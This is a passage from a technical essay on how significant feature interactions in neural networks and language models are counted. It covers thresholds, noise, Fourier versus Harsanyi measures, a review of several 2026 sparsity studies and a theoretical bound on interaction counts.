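The relative rule has the advantage that multiplying the output by a constant doesn't change the count, but it makes every other interaction's status depend on the strongest one. If the coefficient of 10 grew to 20, the 5% threshold would rise to 1, and the count would fall from 11 to 1 even though no other coefficient had changed. If that coefficient disappeared, the threshold would fall to 0.04 and the count would rise to 60. The strongest term may be the effect of a single word, and that effect would then set the threshold for pairs of words. If the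 list includes the empty set, a large output on the fully masked input could also set the threshold on its own. Ren and colleagues exclude the empty set by subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ first.

R-squared targets have a similar weakness. If the largest coefficient is 20, that term alone accounts for 96% of the variation, so reaching an R-squared of 0.95 takes one coefficient instead of 33.

Zhang and colleagues' rule is less sensitive to a single outlier because it averages over inputs, but it applies the same threshold to every input. If the average gap is 20, the threshold is 0.4. For an input that moves the output by only 1, that threshold is 40% of the total change, so the input's interactions may look sparse mainly because they are weak.

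They also use one cut-off to count significant interactions and another to measure faithfulness. The number of interactions above their threshold averages between about 10 and 79, depending on the model, but their R-squared of 0.997 comes from surrogates with the 100 strongest interactions. For the sparsest model, the surrogate therefore has about ten times as many terms as the list of significant interactions.

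### How small terms add up

Suppose the largest of 1,024 Harsanyi interactions has a value of 10, and 1,000 of the others have a strength of 0.01. Each of these 1,000 is a thousandth of the largest and would be negligible under any of the rules above. If they all have the same sign, dropping them changes the output on the complete input by 10, as much as the largest interaction contributes. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3. A plot of sorted strengths looks the same in both cases because strength doesn't include the sign.

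A surrogate can have a high R-squared and still be far off on the complete input. Suppose a model has ten input features. Feature 1 on its own has an interaction value of 10, and each of the other 1,023 sets of features has a value of 0.01. A surrogate that keeps only feature 1's value has an R-squared of 0.97 over all masked inputs, but for the complete input it predicts 10 when the model outputs 20.23. The complete input triggers every small term, while an input with five features unmasked triggers at most 32 of them. Averaged over all masked inputs, the small terms add only 0.57.

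Zhang and colleagues add a constant to their shortened surrogate to make up for the average effect of the dropped terms. In this example, the constant would be 0.57 and would barely reduce the error on the complete input. The surrogate is meant to explain the model's prediction for that input, so the error there is worth reporting separately.

### Why squared Fourier coefficients can be added

The average error from dropping Fourier terms can be computed directly from the sizes of their coefficients. Write $\chi_S(T) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$ for the parity pattern of a set $S$, and let $\mathbb{E}_T$ be the average over all $2^n$ masked inputs. In the product $\chi_S(T)\chi_R(T)$, the features shared by $S$ and $R$ cancel, which leaves the parity of the features in exactly one of the two sets. If $S$ and $R$ differ, there is at least one such feature, and unmasking it flips the sign of the product.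 The masked inputs therefore fall into pairs with opposite signs, so $\mathbb{E}_T[\chi_S(T)\chi_R(T)] = 0$. If $S = R$, the product is always 1.

Now drop a collection $D$ of coefficients. The error on the input $T$ is $\sum_{S \in D} F(S)\chi_S(T)$, and its mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(\sum_{S \in D} F(S)\chi_S(T)\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{S \in D}\sum_{R \in D} F(S)F(R)\,\mathbb{E}_T[\chi_S(T)\chi_R(T)] = \sum_{S \in D} F(S)^2.$$

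Only the terms with $S = R$ survive. Mathematicians call this Parseval's identity. If the surrogate keeps the constant term, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{S \in D} F(S)^2}{\sum_{S \neq \varnothing} F(S)^2}.$$

So for any fixed number of parities, keeping those with the largest coefficients gives the best fit. Dropping 1,000 coefficients of 0.01 produces a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of 0.32, whatever their signs. These figures are averages, and the error on a particular input can be much larger. If all 1,000 coefficients are positive, the error is 10 on the fully masked input, where every parity equals 1. With other signs, the error could be just as large on the complete input.

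Harsanyi interactions have no such rule because AND patterns overlap. The product of the ANDs of $S$ and $R$ is the AND of all the features in either set, which equals 1 on a fraction $2^{-|S \cup R|}$ of masked inputs. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\sum_{S \in D}\sum_{R \in D} \frac{I(S)\,I(R)}{2^{|S \cup R|}},$$

and every pair of dropped terms contributes. Take a function with $I(1) = 1$ and $I(12) = -1$, which outputs 1 only when feature 1 is unmasked and feature 2 is masked. Dropping just $I(1)$ gives a mean squared error of 1/2. Dropping both gives 1/4, so the surrogate improves when it loses a second term.

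Ranking Harsanyi interactions by strength can also give a misleading picture of how much each contributes to R-squared. Dropping a single-feature interaction of strength 10 raises the mean squared error by 50. Dropping an interaction of strength 10 among all ten features raises it by only about 0.1, because that interaction affects just one input in 1,024. The two interactions contribute equally to the prediction on the complete input.

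### The noise floor

A network normally gives the same output, or nearly the same, each time it runs on the same input. Some of the "noise" comes from rounding, since *SPEX*, for example, ran its language models with eight-bit arithmetic. Some comes from estimating an output by sampling several answers. Researchers also use the word for small irregularities in the function that are repeatable but that they aren't trying to explain.

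Ren and colleagues show what noise does to Harsanyi interactions. Suppose every output $v(T)$ carries an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. An interaction of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs. The variances of independent errors add up whether the outputs enter with a plus or a minus sign, so

$$\text{Var}\,[I(S)] = 2^k\sigma^2.$$

The standard deviation is $2\sigma$ for a pair, about $5.7\sigma$ for a set of five and $32\sigma$ for a set of ten.

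A modest difference in numerical precision can determine whether a model looks sparse. Suppose a model has ten features and its strongest interaction is 10, so the 5% threshold is 0.5. If its outputs have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 1% of the strongest interaction, about 380 of the 1,024 sets would exceed the threshold on average even if their true values were all zero. If the errors were ten times smaller, the expected number would be below one.

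A Fourier coefficient also combines outputs, but it divides their sum by $2^n$, so its variance is $\sigma^2/2^n$. With ten features, its standard deviation is $\sigma/32$. This lower noise doesn't always make a Fourier coefficient easier to detect, because the coefficient itself can be small too. For the AND of ten features, each Fourier coefficient is only about 0.001, which makes it as hard to tell from noise as the single Harsanyi interaction.

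For small sets, Banzhaf interactions are less noisy than Harsanyi interactions. A pair's Banzhaf interaction, which is four times its Fourier coefficient, has a standard deviation of $\sigma/8$, compared with $2\sigma$ for its Harsanyi interaction, because the Banzhaf interaction is computed from all 1,024 outputs and the Harsanyi interaction from only four.

*SPEX* reports that the earlier algorithm by Kang and colleagues, which searches for Harsanyi interactions directly, fails in practice because of amplified noise. *SPEX* instead estimates a short list of Fourier coefficients, then converts the resulting surrogate to Harsanyi interactions, so noise in the discarded coefficients does not affect the Harsanyi values.

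Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, instead adjust the outputs, using the small corrections that the AND-OR fitting procedure allows. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, still includes this step.

Small corrections can remove very large interactions. Zhang and colleagues let the surrogate differ from the model by up to 2% of the average output gap. A deviation of exactly that size whose sign flips with each additional unmasked feature would be barely visible in any output, but it would change the Harsanyi interaction of all ten features by 1,024 × 0.02, or about 20 times the average output gap. Leaving out such a deviation may well be sensible, but a finding of "no significant high-order interactions" can then depend on the tolerance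 as well as on the network.

### Large effects and statistically significant effects

A statistical test checks whether random error could have produced a value this far from zero, not whether the value is large. An interaction of 0.001 can be statistically significant if the error is tiny, and an interaction of 3 can fail the test if the error is large.

Experimenters have tested interactions in this sense for decades. In a two-level factorial experiment, each of $n$ factors is set low or high, and the experimenter may run all $2^n$ combinations, which is the same design as masking every subset of $n$ features. The effect of a set of factors is the difference between two averages, each over half of the runs, and it equals twice the set's Fourier coefficient, up to sign.

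If the experimenter runs each combination only once, they can't estimate the error from repeated runs. NIST's *Half-normal probability plot* describes a method for this case, developed by the statistician Cuthbert Daniel. Every effect has the same standard deviation because each is a difference between averages of the same number of runs. Effects whose true value is close to zero therefore behave like draws from one normal distribution centred on zero. The experimenter sorts the effects by absolute size and plots them against the sizes expected from such draws. Unimportant effects lie along a straight line from the origin, and important ones lie far from that line.

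Reading such a plot takes judgement, so analysts often add a numerical rule by Russell Lenth. Grömping (2015), in *Augmented Half Normal Effects Plots*, gives the steps:

1. Multiply the median strength by 1.5 to get a first estimate $s_0$ of the standard error.
2. Set aside every strength of $2.5\,s_0$ or more and multiply the median of the rest by 1.5. This is the pseudo standard error.
3. Multiply the pseudo standard error by a critical value from the $t$ distribution, with a third as many degrees of freedom as there are effects. An effect that exceeds this margin deserves investigation.

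The method uses a factor of 1.5 because half of all draws from a normal distribution centred on zero lie within about two-thirds of a standard deviation of zero. In Grömping's example, which estimates 15 coefficients from an experiment on the shrinkage of moulded parts, the pseudo standard error is 0.047 and the margin is 0.101. Grömping uses a simulated critical value because several statisticians have found the $t$ value too cautious.

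Both methods need estimates that are uncorrelated and equally precise. Fourier coefficients meet this requirement if the errors in the model's outputs are independent and have equal variance. Harsanyi interactions don't, because the variance of their estimates doubles with each order, and the estimates for overlapping sets are correlated because they use some of the same outputs.

Lenth's rule also assumes that most true effects are zero, so it can't be used as evidence that they are. If all 1,023 coefficients had a strength of exactly 1, the function would be as far from sparse as possible. But the pseudo standard error would be 1.5 and the margin about 3, so no coefficient would count as significant.

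### Tests on the interactions of trained models

When a deterministic network is evaluated on every masked version of an input, its interaction values have no sampling error, so they don't need a statistical test. An interaction value of 0.0001 is then a real property of the network, though a trivial one. Statistical tests are useful for questions that go beyond one network and one input, such as whether an interaction improves predictions on new data or reappears in a second network.

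*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) presents iSHAP, a method that uses a statistical test to keep spurious interactions out of an explanation. In *iLOCO*, Little, Zheng and Allen (2025) retrain the model without feature $j$, without feature $k$ and without both, and measure how much the prediction error on held-out data rises each time. The interaction score is the sum of the two separate rises minus the joint rise. Each held-out example gives an estimate of the score, so they can compute a confidence interval without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The score can be strongly negative when two important features are correlated, because a retrained model can replace either one with the other but can't replace both.

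Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, test whether an interaction replicates. Their method, LENS, trains two models on separate parts of the data. For each pair of features, it tabulates the first model's average prediction at each combination of values, then subtracts the two features' separate effects to get the pair's interaction pattern. LENS then measures how much of that pattern the second model reproduces on a third part of the data.

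In French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern. Selecting the top five or more pairs by strength would have kept both.

Gao and Sun prove that a rule based only on the reproduced share can keep arbitrarily weak patterns, because the same learning algorithm may produce the same faint artefact twice. They therefore require the reproduced strength to be significantly above three minimums: a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. They also correct for testing many pairs at once, because a thousand uncorrected tests at the 5% level would yield about 50 false positives if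 no interaction were real.

On synthetic benchmarks with known answers, LENS found 91% of the interactions that move predictions by at least 2% of their spread, and it selected no false pairs. A competing test, DIAMOND, found 45% of them.

The insurance example also shows that the statistical part can contribute little when data are plentiful. With 179,000 evaluation rows, the vehicle age and brand pair lay about 370 standard errors above its minimum, and the age and region pair about 270 below. Gao and Sun observe that the list then depends on the minimums and hardly at all on the level of the test, so someone still has to choose the 2% and the quarter.

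LENS and iLOCO also measure effects across a whole dataset, and LENS considers only pairs, whereas the sparsity thesis is about all $2^n$ sets of features for a single input. Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing whether interactions of that kind replicate. They train two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and check which significant interactions in one are also significant, with the same sign, in the other. Shared interactions account for more than 70% of the total effect at order 1 but only about a third at order 6.

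### What a claim of sparsity has to state

A statement such as "this model has 50 significant interactions" should come with the interaction index used, the number of features, and the threshold. The threshold should be given both as a rule and as a number on the output scale, so that readers can see whether one extreme value set it. The statement should also come with a measure of how well a surrogate built from exactly the significant interactions fits the model, including both R-squared and the error on the complete input.

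Finally, the claim should come with an estimate of the noise in the outputs and the size of any corrections made to them. With ten features and independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest-order Harsanyi interaction must exceed about $64\sigma$ in magnitude to be two standard deviations from zero.

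## How many significant interactions have been measured in trained models?

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published counts of significant interactions for image classifiers, PointNet (a network that classifies 3D point clouds) and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose nine or ten features of each input, ran the network on every masked version, and fitted AND and OR interactions to the outputs. Ten features have 2,048 possible interactions, 1,024 of each type. The networks averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 significant interactions per input. Surrogates built from the 100 strongest interactions reached an R-squared of 0.997.

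| Networks | Inputs | Features they masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 and three ResNets (image classifiers) | 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category | the 10 most active blocks of a 5 × 5 grid |
| Qwen2.5, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 language models | 100 sentences on topics such as trade and public health | 10 words or phrases, picked by hand |
| PointNet | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts, such as the seat and the front wheel |

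Everything outside the chosen features stayed visible in every run. For an image, that means 15 of the 25 blocks.

An R-squared of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the outputs' standard deviation over masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues pool the squared errors from all inputs, so the inputs whose output varies most under masking largely determine the R-squared, and a poor fit on an input whose output barely changes would hardly lower it.

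Zhang and colleagues also checked whether sparsity depends on a model's size. Smaller networks might encode fewer interactions, or extra, noisy ones because they represent their inputs less well. The Qwen2.5 models in the comparison range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers report that sparsity "remained relatively stable across all model sizes". They conclude that sparsity is an intrinsic principle of what networks learn.

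The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. It is evidence against the idea that only small networks have sparse interactions, but "relatively stable" is a loose description when the highest average count across all the networks in the study is nearly eight times the lowest. Every model size was also tested with only ten features, so the results don't show whether larger models use more interactions when they have more words to combine.

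### Other counts from 2026

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared pairs of language models that predict the same next token. They took 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and chose ten meaningful words at random from each prompt. For each predicted token, they found 2 to 22 interactions that the models shared and 58 to 78 that they did not. That suggests roughly 60 to 100 significant interactions per model, although they don't give the value of their threshold. They left out larger models and closed frontier models because of the computation required.

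Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, studied how deleting some of a network's parameters (pruning) changes its interactions. They examined four language models and eight image classifiers. For each network, they typically found no more than 5,000 significant interactions across 100 inputs, an average of at most 50 per input.

Their pruning results suggest that a count based on strength can include many interactions that the network could lose without making more mistakes. Light pruning of two image classifiers removed about 70% of the total strength of interactions among four or more features, but only about 18% of the strength of interactions among fewer features. Accuracy stayed at about 92%, and the positive and negative effects that disappeared cancelled each other almost completely.

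*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, the study of fine-tuned language models, plots interactions sorted by strength instead of counting the significant ones. In four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, each tested on 20 inputs, a few interactions are strong and the rest are close to zero. During fine-tuning, many interactions, mostly of high order, disappear within about the first 1,000 training steps and many new ones appear later, so the number of significant interactions depends on when in training they are counted.

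This study and Lou and colleagues' paper both merge the interactions from 20 inputs into one curve and divide every strength by the largest in the merged set, which can make the interactions look sparser than they are on most inputs. Suppose the strongest interaction on one input is 10, while each of the other 19 inputs has hundreds of interactions of about 0.4. Those hundreds all appear at 4% of the maximum, so the plot looks sparse even though the interactions on 19 of the 20 inputs are not. A separate curve for each input would avoid this.

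The papers on fine-tuning, pruning and agreement between models all repeat the figure "50 to 150 interactions", but two of them attribute it to the theoretical paper by Ren, Gao and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as three separate measurements. Li and colleagues' own count of at most 50 is at the bottom of that range, and some of Zhang and colleagues' averages are well below it.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

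Some researchers report sparsity as a percentage of all possible interactions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined language models that answer multiple-choice questions, with the words of the question and the options as features. The strongest 3% or 5% of the AND and OR interactions were enough to match the models' outputs closely on all masked inputs.

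One of their example questions asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Its nine words and four one-word options make 13 features and 16,384 possible interactions. Three to five per cent of these is about 490 to 820 interactions, so the explanation is very long even though the question is short.

Each additional feature doubles the number of possible interactions, so if the percentage that are significant stays the same, the list of significant interactions doubles too. Ten per cent is about 100 interactions for ten features and about 105,000 for 20. For the list to stay readable, the percentage has to fall by almost half with each new feature.

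In an earlier test with more features, Kang and colleagues evaluated every masked version of inputs with close to 20 features. They found that a few thousand of about a million coefficients were enough to approximate the outputs.

| Study | Features | Possible terms | Terms counted or kept | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, significant interactions | 10 | 2,048 | 10 to 79 | 0.5% to 4% |
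| Zhang and colleagues, surrogate | 10 | 2,048 | 100 | 5% |
| Lou and colleagues | 10 | 2,048 | about 60 to 100 | 3% to 5% |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 2,048 | up to about 50 | up to 2.4% |
| Qin and colleagues, egg question | 13 | 16,384 | about 490 to 820 | 3% to 5% |
| Kang and colleagues | about 20 | about 1 million | a few thousand | a few tenths of 1% |

PointNet, with nine features, has only 1,024 possible interactions. These studies use different models, outputs and cut-offs, so the table can't show how fast the list of significant interactions grows. Still, Kang and colleagues report one of the smallest percentages and the longest list. Their result is good evidence that a surrogate can be much smaller than the full set of outputs, but the list is too long for a person to read as an explanation.

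The figure of 2,048 also makes the ten-feature results look sparser than they are, because the surrogate has to reproduce only 1,024 outputs. A surrogate with 100 terms has about a tenth as many terms as there are outputs, although 100 is only about a twentieth of 2,048.

For inputs with hundreds of features, the percentage of non-zero coefficients becomes almost meaningless. *SPEX* reports this percentage for the Fourier coefficients of its surrogates. With 350 features there are about $2 \times 10^{105}$ possible coefficients, so a surrogate with 200 non-zero coefficients uses about $10^{-101}$ per cent of them, and one with 20,000 uses about $10^{-99}$ per cent. Both surrogates look extremely sparse by this measure, but only the one with 200 coefficients is short enough to be useful to a reader.

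Researchers would find a percentage this small even if the model were not sparse at all. Running a model 100,000 times gives 100,000 outputs, which can determine at most 100,000 coefficients. With 350 features, even that many would be less than $10^{-98}$ per cent of the total.

For long inputs, the number of terms is useful evidence when reported with the surrogate's accuracy on masked inputs. *ProxySPEX* needed roughly 200 Fourier coefficients to match the faithfulness of its full surrogate on film reviews and captioned images. Those coefficients also miss whatever the full surrogate misses about the model. The count is still more informative than any percentage, because 200 is a small number however many features there are.

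### Does the fitting penalty create the sparsity?

The 2026 counts of AND and OR interactions all come from fits that minimise the interactions' total absolute strength. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this objective "is designed to encourage sparsity" and ask whether the interactions are truly sparse in practice. They answer by counting the interactions that the fit produces, but we can't tell from the count alone how much of the sparsity comes from the network and how much from the objective.

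The accuracy of the short surrogates is better evidence. A penalty can affect which description is selected among those that fit a network's outputs, but it can't make a short description fit if none exists. If the 1,024 outputs were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 100 largest of the 1,023 non-constant Fourier coefficients would give an R-squared of only about 0.43. Choosing 100 terms from the ANDs and ORs would not come close to 0.997 either. The networks' outputs must therefore have a lot of structure that the penalty did not create.

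However, patternless outputs are a weak baseline. Ten features have only 45 pairs, so a list of 100 AND interactions can include every single feature, every pair and 45 of the 120 triples. If a network's output depended mostly on individual words, with some pairwise effects, 100 terms would fit it well even if every pair had a sizeable interaction. With so few features, low degree alone can produce the reported accuracy, so the result does not show that the network uses only a few of the available pairs.

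Calculations without a penalty provide a separate check. The Harsanyi interactions can be calculated directly from the model's outputs on every masked input, without fitting. Ren, Li and colleagues plotted such interactions for small networks with 8 to 12 features and found the steep drop described earlier. Sorting and rescaling alone would not produce that drop, because with ten features and patternless outputs, about two-thirds of the Harsanyi interactions would exceed 5% of the strongest one.

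Their small adjustments to the baseline values also favoured sparsity, but these seem to have had less influence than the AND-OR fit, which can divide each of the 1,024 outputs freely between two families of terms. The curves and Kang and colleagues' exhaustive test together make it unlikely that the penalty creates all the sparsity.

The penalty can still change the count a great deal. An OR of ten words is one interaction in the AND-OR fit but 1,023 in the Harsanyi calculation, so a network that averages 79 AND and OR interactions may have a very different number of significant Harsanyi interactions. Comparing a 2026 count with an earlier Harsanyi count, or with a theorem about Harsanyi interactions, requires both the AND-OR and Harsanyi counts for the same outputs.

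The tolerance in the fit also affects the count. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a significant interaction at 2% of the average output gap, and they let the surrogate miss each output by up to the same amount. Suppose a feature's only effect is to raise the output by 4% of that gap. The fit can raise every output without the feature by 2% of the gap and lower every output with it by the same amount, which removes the effect from the count even though it is twice the threshold. Lou and colleagues allow a smaller correction, up to 1% of the output gap on the input in question.

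The fitted list also isn't very stable. Li and colleagues note that the interactions are sensitive to how the fit divides the output between its AND and OR parts, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable. They therefore fit the original and pruned networks together, with a penalty that is lower when both have the same interactions. This is a reasonable way to choose between equally good descriptions, but it also favours finding that interactions survived the pruning.

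A good control would be to run the same fit, with the same threshold and tolerance, on an untrained copy of each network. Another would be to shuffle a trained network's outputs among the masked inputs, which keeps the output values but destroys their pattern. If the untrained network had about as many significant interactions as the trained one, training could not be the cause of the sparsity. If the untrained network or the shuffled outputs had many more, the difference would measure how much of the reduction comes from what the network has learned.

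### What choosing ten words hides

Researchers limit themselves to about ten features because the number of model runs doubles with each added feature. Lou and colleagues need 1,024 runs per prompt, plus 30 to 60 seconds to fit the interactions. The features they leave out stay in the input in every run, as fixed context for the ten chosen ones.

By the earlier rule for interactions in context, the Harsanyi interaction measured for a set of chosen features then includes every interaction that the set forms with the visible background. Zhang and colleagues' images have 15 background blocks, so the value for a single pair of blocks is the sum of $2^{15}$, or 32,768, interactions on the full grid, one for each subset of the background. Li and colleagues use a 7 × 7 grid for their ImageNet classifiers and leave 39 blocks visible, so each value is the sum of about 550 billion interactions. These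 sums describe the AND terms before any penalty, but the AND-OR fits start from the same restricted set of outputs.

The sum can be zero even when its terms are large. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the 25 blocks is visible and 0 otherwise. It has more than 33 million non-zero Harsanyi interactions. But if 15 blocks are always visible, its output is always 1, so a test on the other ten finds no interactions.

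The full input has at least as many non-zero Harsanyi interactions as are measured among ten chosen features. Each interaction on the full grid contributes to exactly one set of chosen blocks, made up of those of its members that are among the ten. Choosing ten features can therefore merge or cancel non-zero interactions, but it can't create additional ones. A sentence with few non-zero interactions among ten of its words may have few or very many in total.

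The measured interactions also depend on how researchers choose the words. Lou and colleagues remove articles, prepositions and conjunctions before they choose. In the earlier sentence about bad acting and an enjoyable movie, "but" would therefore always stay visible, and its joint effect with "bad" and "enjoyable" would appear to belong to those two words alone. Zhang and colleagues sometimes treat several words as one feature, which hides any interaction among them. Qin and colleagues give the example of "green hand", an expression for a beginner. The joint effect of its two words is a pairwise interaction if they are separate features, but becomes part of a single feature's effect if they are combined.

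The way features are selected could also make the count higher than it would be for typical features. Zhang and colleagues use the most active image blocks, and Li and colleagues use the patches that a separate attribution method rates as most important. Ten such patches probably interact more than ten patches of empty sky would. A count for important patches is weak evidence about the average patch, but it may be a harder test of sparsity than a count for randomly chosen patches.

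Qin and colleagues kept the question and options the same and changed only minor formatting in the surrounding prompt, such as separators or letter case ("Answers" to "ANSWERS"). In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the significant interactions reversed sign, more than doubled in strength, or fell to less than half their original strength, even when the model gave the same answer. The words that researchers leave in the background therefore probably affect the interactions they measure.

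*Reconciling Contradictory Views* argues that ten features are usually enough because language models rely on a small number of text segments for each prediction. That may be true for many prompts, but a surrogate's accuracy on masked versions of ten segments can't confirm it, since the other segments never change. To test the claim, researchers would have to mask them too and measure how much the output changes.

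In the language-model studies, the value function also concerns only a single token, such as the next word of a sentence or the answer to a multiple-choice question, so each count applies to one prediction. A long answer consists of many such predictions, each with its own set of interactions. Lou and colleagues note that their results may not fully describe multi-step reasoning or the writing of longer texts.

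### How independent is the evidence?

The counts and curves come mainly from two research groups. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the corresponding author of the fine-tuning study and of the 2026 papers by Zhang and colleagues, Lou and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. The prompt-sensitivity paper comes from Tongji University, but its senior author, Wen Shen, and Zhang both co-wrote the theoretical paper by Ren, Gao and colleagues. There is also some commercial interest, as Yao Yan, who co-wrote the paper on agreement between models, lists an affiliation with SymTrustAI, which markets a platform for diagnosing AI models.

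These five papers have authors in common, and all use Li and Zhang's method for extracting AND and OR interactions. Several also study the same Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues each use 100 sentences for their language models and list the same ten topics, from corporate restructuring to climate and energy equity. The agreement among the five papers shows that this method gives similar results across many networks, but it is much weaker evidence that a different method would give the same counts.

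The second group, around Justin Kang and Kannan Ramchandran at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the exhaustive test with about 20 features as well as *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX*. Its work is a more useful check because it doesn't depend on the AND-OR fit, and its two search algorithms use Fourier coefficients and handle much longer inputs. Both groups find that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs well with far fewer terms than there are masked inputs. I put more weight on this agreement than on the similar counts within the first group.

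The Berkeley group's results for long inputs are also limited, because its algorithms can return only sparse surrogates. High accuracy on new masked inputs shows that the search succeeded for those models and tasks. If accuracy is low, the model may not be sparse, or the algorithm may have missed the important terms. Exhaustive tests avoid this ambiguity and are feasible for somewhat more than ten features. At 100 model runs per second, testing all masked versions of an input with 16 features takes about 11 minutes. An outside group could compute the unpenalised Harsanyi and Fourier coefficients for recent language models on inputs of that size, using whole short sentences so that no words remain in the background.

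## Why would a trained network have few significant interactions?

To expect sparse interactions in models that nobody has tested, we need a reason beyond measured counts. In their theoretical paper, Ren and colleagues argue that a network can't have many strong interactions if its output changes gradually as features are masked. Zhang and colleagues revised the argument in 2026. Both versions use only average outputs, so they apply to any architecture.

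### From average outputs to totals

Let $u(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ be the change in output from keeping the features in $S$, and let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average of $u(S)$ over all sets of $m$ features. Ren and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. No interaction has an order above some number $M$, which is smaller than $n$.
2. The average output never falls as more features are kept, so $\bar u^{(m')} \le \bar u^{(m)}$ whenever $m' \le m$.
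3. The average output doesn't fall too fast under masking. For some positive $p$, $\bar u^{(m')} \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u^{(m)}$ whenever $m' \le m$.

With $p = 1$, an input with half of its features masked must keep at least half of the average output, and with $p = 2$, at least a quarter.

The second and third assumptions describe a good classifier, which should be more confident when more of an object is visible and should still work when part of it is hidden. For the first assumption, Ren and colleagues point out that an AND of 100 features disappears when any one of them is masked. They regard such a pattern as overfitting and expect networks to learn it rarely. They also derive the assumption from a Taylor expansion of the output around the baseline values. In this expansion, $I(S)$ collects the terms that involve exactly the features in $S$, so a function with no derivatives above order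 $M$ has no interactions above order $M$. This derivation needs a smooth function, and many networks have kinks in their output, so the proof relies directly on the assumption about interactions.

The proof starts by adding up the interactions of each order. Let $A^{(k)}$ be the sum of $I(S)$ over all sets of $k$ features. Let $q_{m,k}$ be the probability that a random set of $m$ features contains a given set of $k$ features:

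$$q_{m,k} = \frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}.$$

The average output with $m$ features kept is then

$$\bar u^{(m)} = q_{m,1}A^{(1)} + q_{m,2}A^{(2)} + \dots + q_{m,M}A^{(M)}.$$

An example in the paper's appendix has five features and the output $z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is kept and 0 if it is masked. The interaction values of orders 1, 2 and 3 sum to 2, 2 and 1, respectively. With two features kept, the average output is 2/5 × 2 + 1/10 × 2 = 1. The averages with one to five features kept are 0.4, 1, 1.9, 3.2 and 5.

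The calculation also works in reverse. Ren and colleagues prove that the averages determine the totals, and the totals have an explicit formula:

$$A^{(k)} = \binom{n}{k} \sum_{j=0}^{k} (-1)^{k-j} \binom{k}{j}\, \bar u^{(j)}.$$

In the example, $A^{(2)}$ = 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 2. So the totals depend on the network only through $n$ averages, however complicated the network is. Assumptions 2 and 3 limit those averages. Setting $m' = 1$ in the third gives

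$$0 \le \bar u^{(m)} \le m^p\, \bar u^{(1)}.$$

Ren and colleagues conclude from this that the total for each order is at most on the scale of $n^{p+\delta}\,\bar u^{(1)}$, where $\delta$ is a correction that depends on the network.

### From totals to a count

A total of 10 could come from ten interactions of strength 1, or from thousands of positive and negative interactions that nearly cancel. To tell these cases apart, the proof uses a cancellation ratio:

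$$\eta^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|}.$$

Its size is 1 if all interactions of order $k$ have the same sign, and it is close to 0 if they nearly cancel. The total strength of the interactions of order $k$ is therefore $|A^{(k)}|/|\eta^{(k)}|$. If $\tau$ is the threshold, each significant interaction accounts for at least $\tau$ of that strength, so the number of significant interactions of order $k$ satisfies

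$$R^{(k)} \le \frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}.$$

If $p$ and $\delta$ are small and there is little cancellation, this limit grows slowly with $n$, while the number of possible sets of $k$ features grows roughly as $n^k$.

### The checks on real networks

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, using ten words from each sentence as features. They also compared the count with the bound for a small network trained on the TV news table. Each input had 1,024 possible interactions.

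| Model | Inputs with rising averages | Significant interactions, average | Bound, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| TV news network | – | 54.4 | 229.1 |

The exponent $p$ was about 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models and about 9.9 to 19.7 for a network trained to recognise parity, a task where the argument should fail. The exponent therefore separates ordinary language tasks from this one.

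Language-model inputs that broke the second assumption had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many significant interactions as those that satisfied it, but still averaged no more than 80. Rising averages seem to go together with sparsity but aren't necessary for it. The number of significant interactions also varies widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, its standard deviation is 52, nearly twice the mean.

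Ren and colleagues selected sentences in a way that made the second assumption easier to satisfy. They discarded sentences for which unmasking all ten words raised the output by less than a set minimum, so every remaining sequence of averages ended well above its starting point. They also discarded predictions of words such as "the". Before counting interactions, they let the fitting procedure adjust each output by up to 4% of the gap between the outputs for the complete and fully masked inputs, which also favours sparsity.

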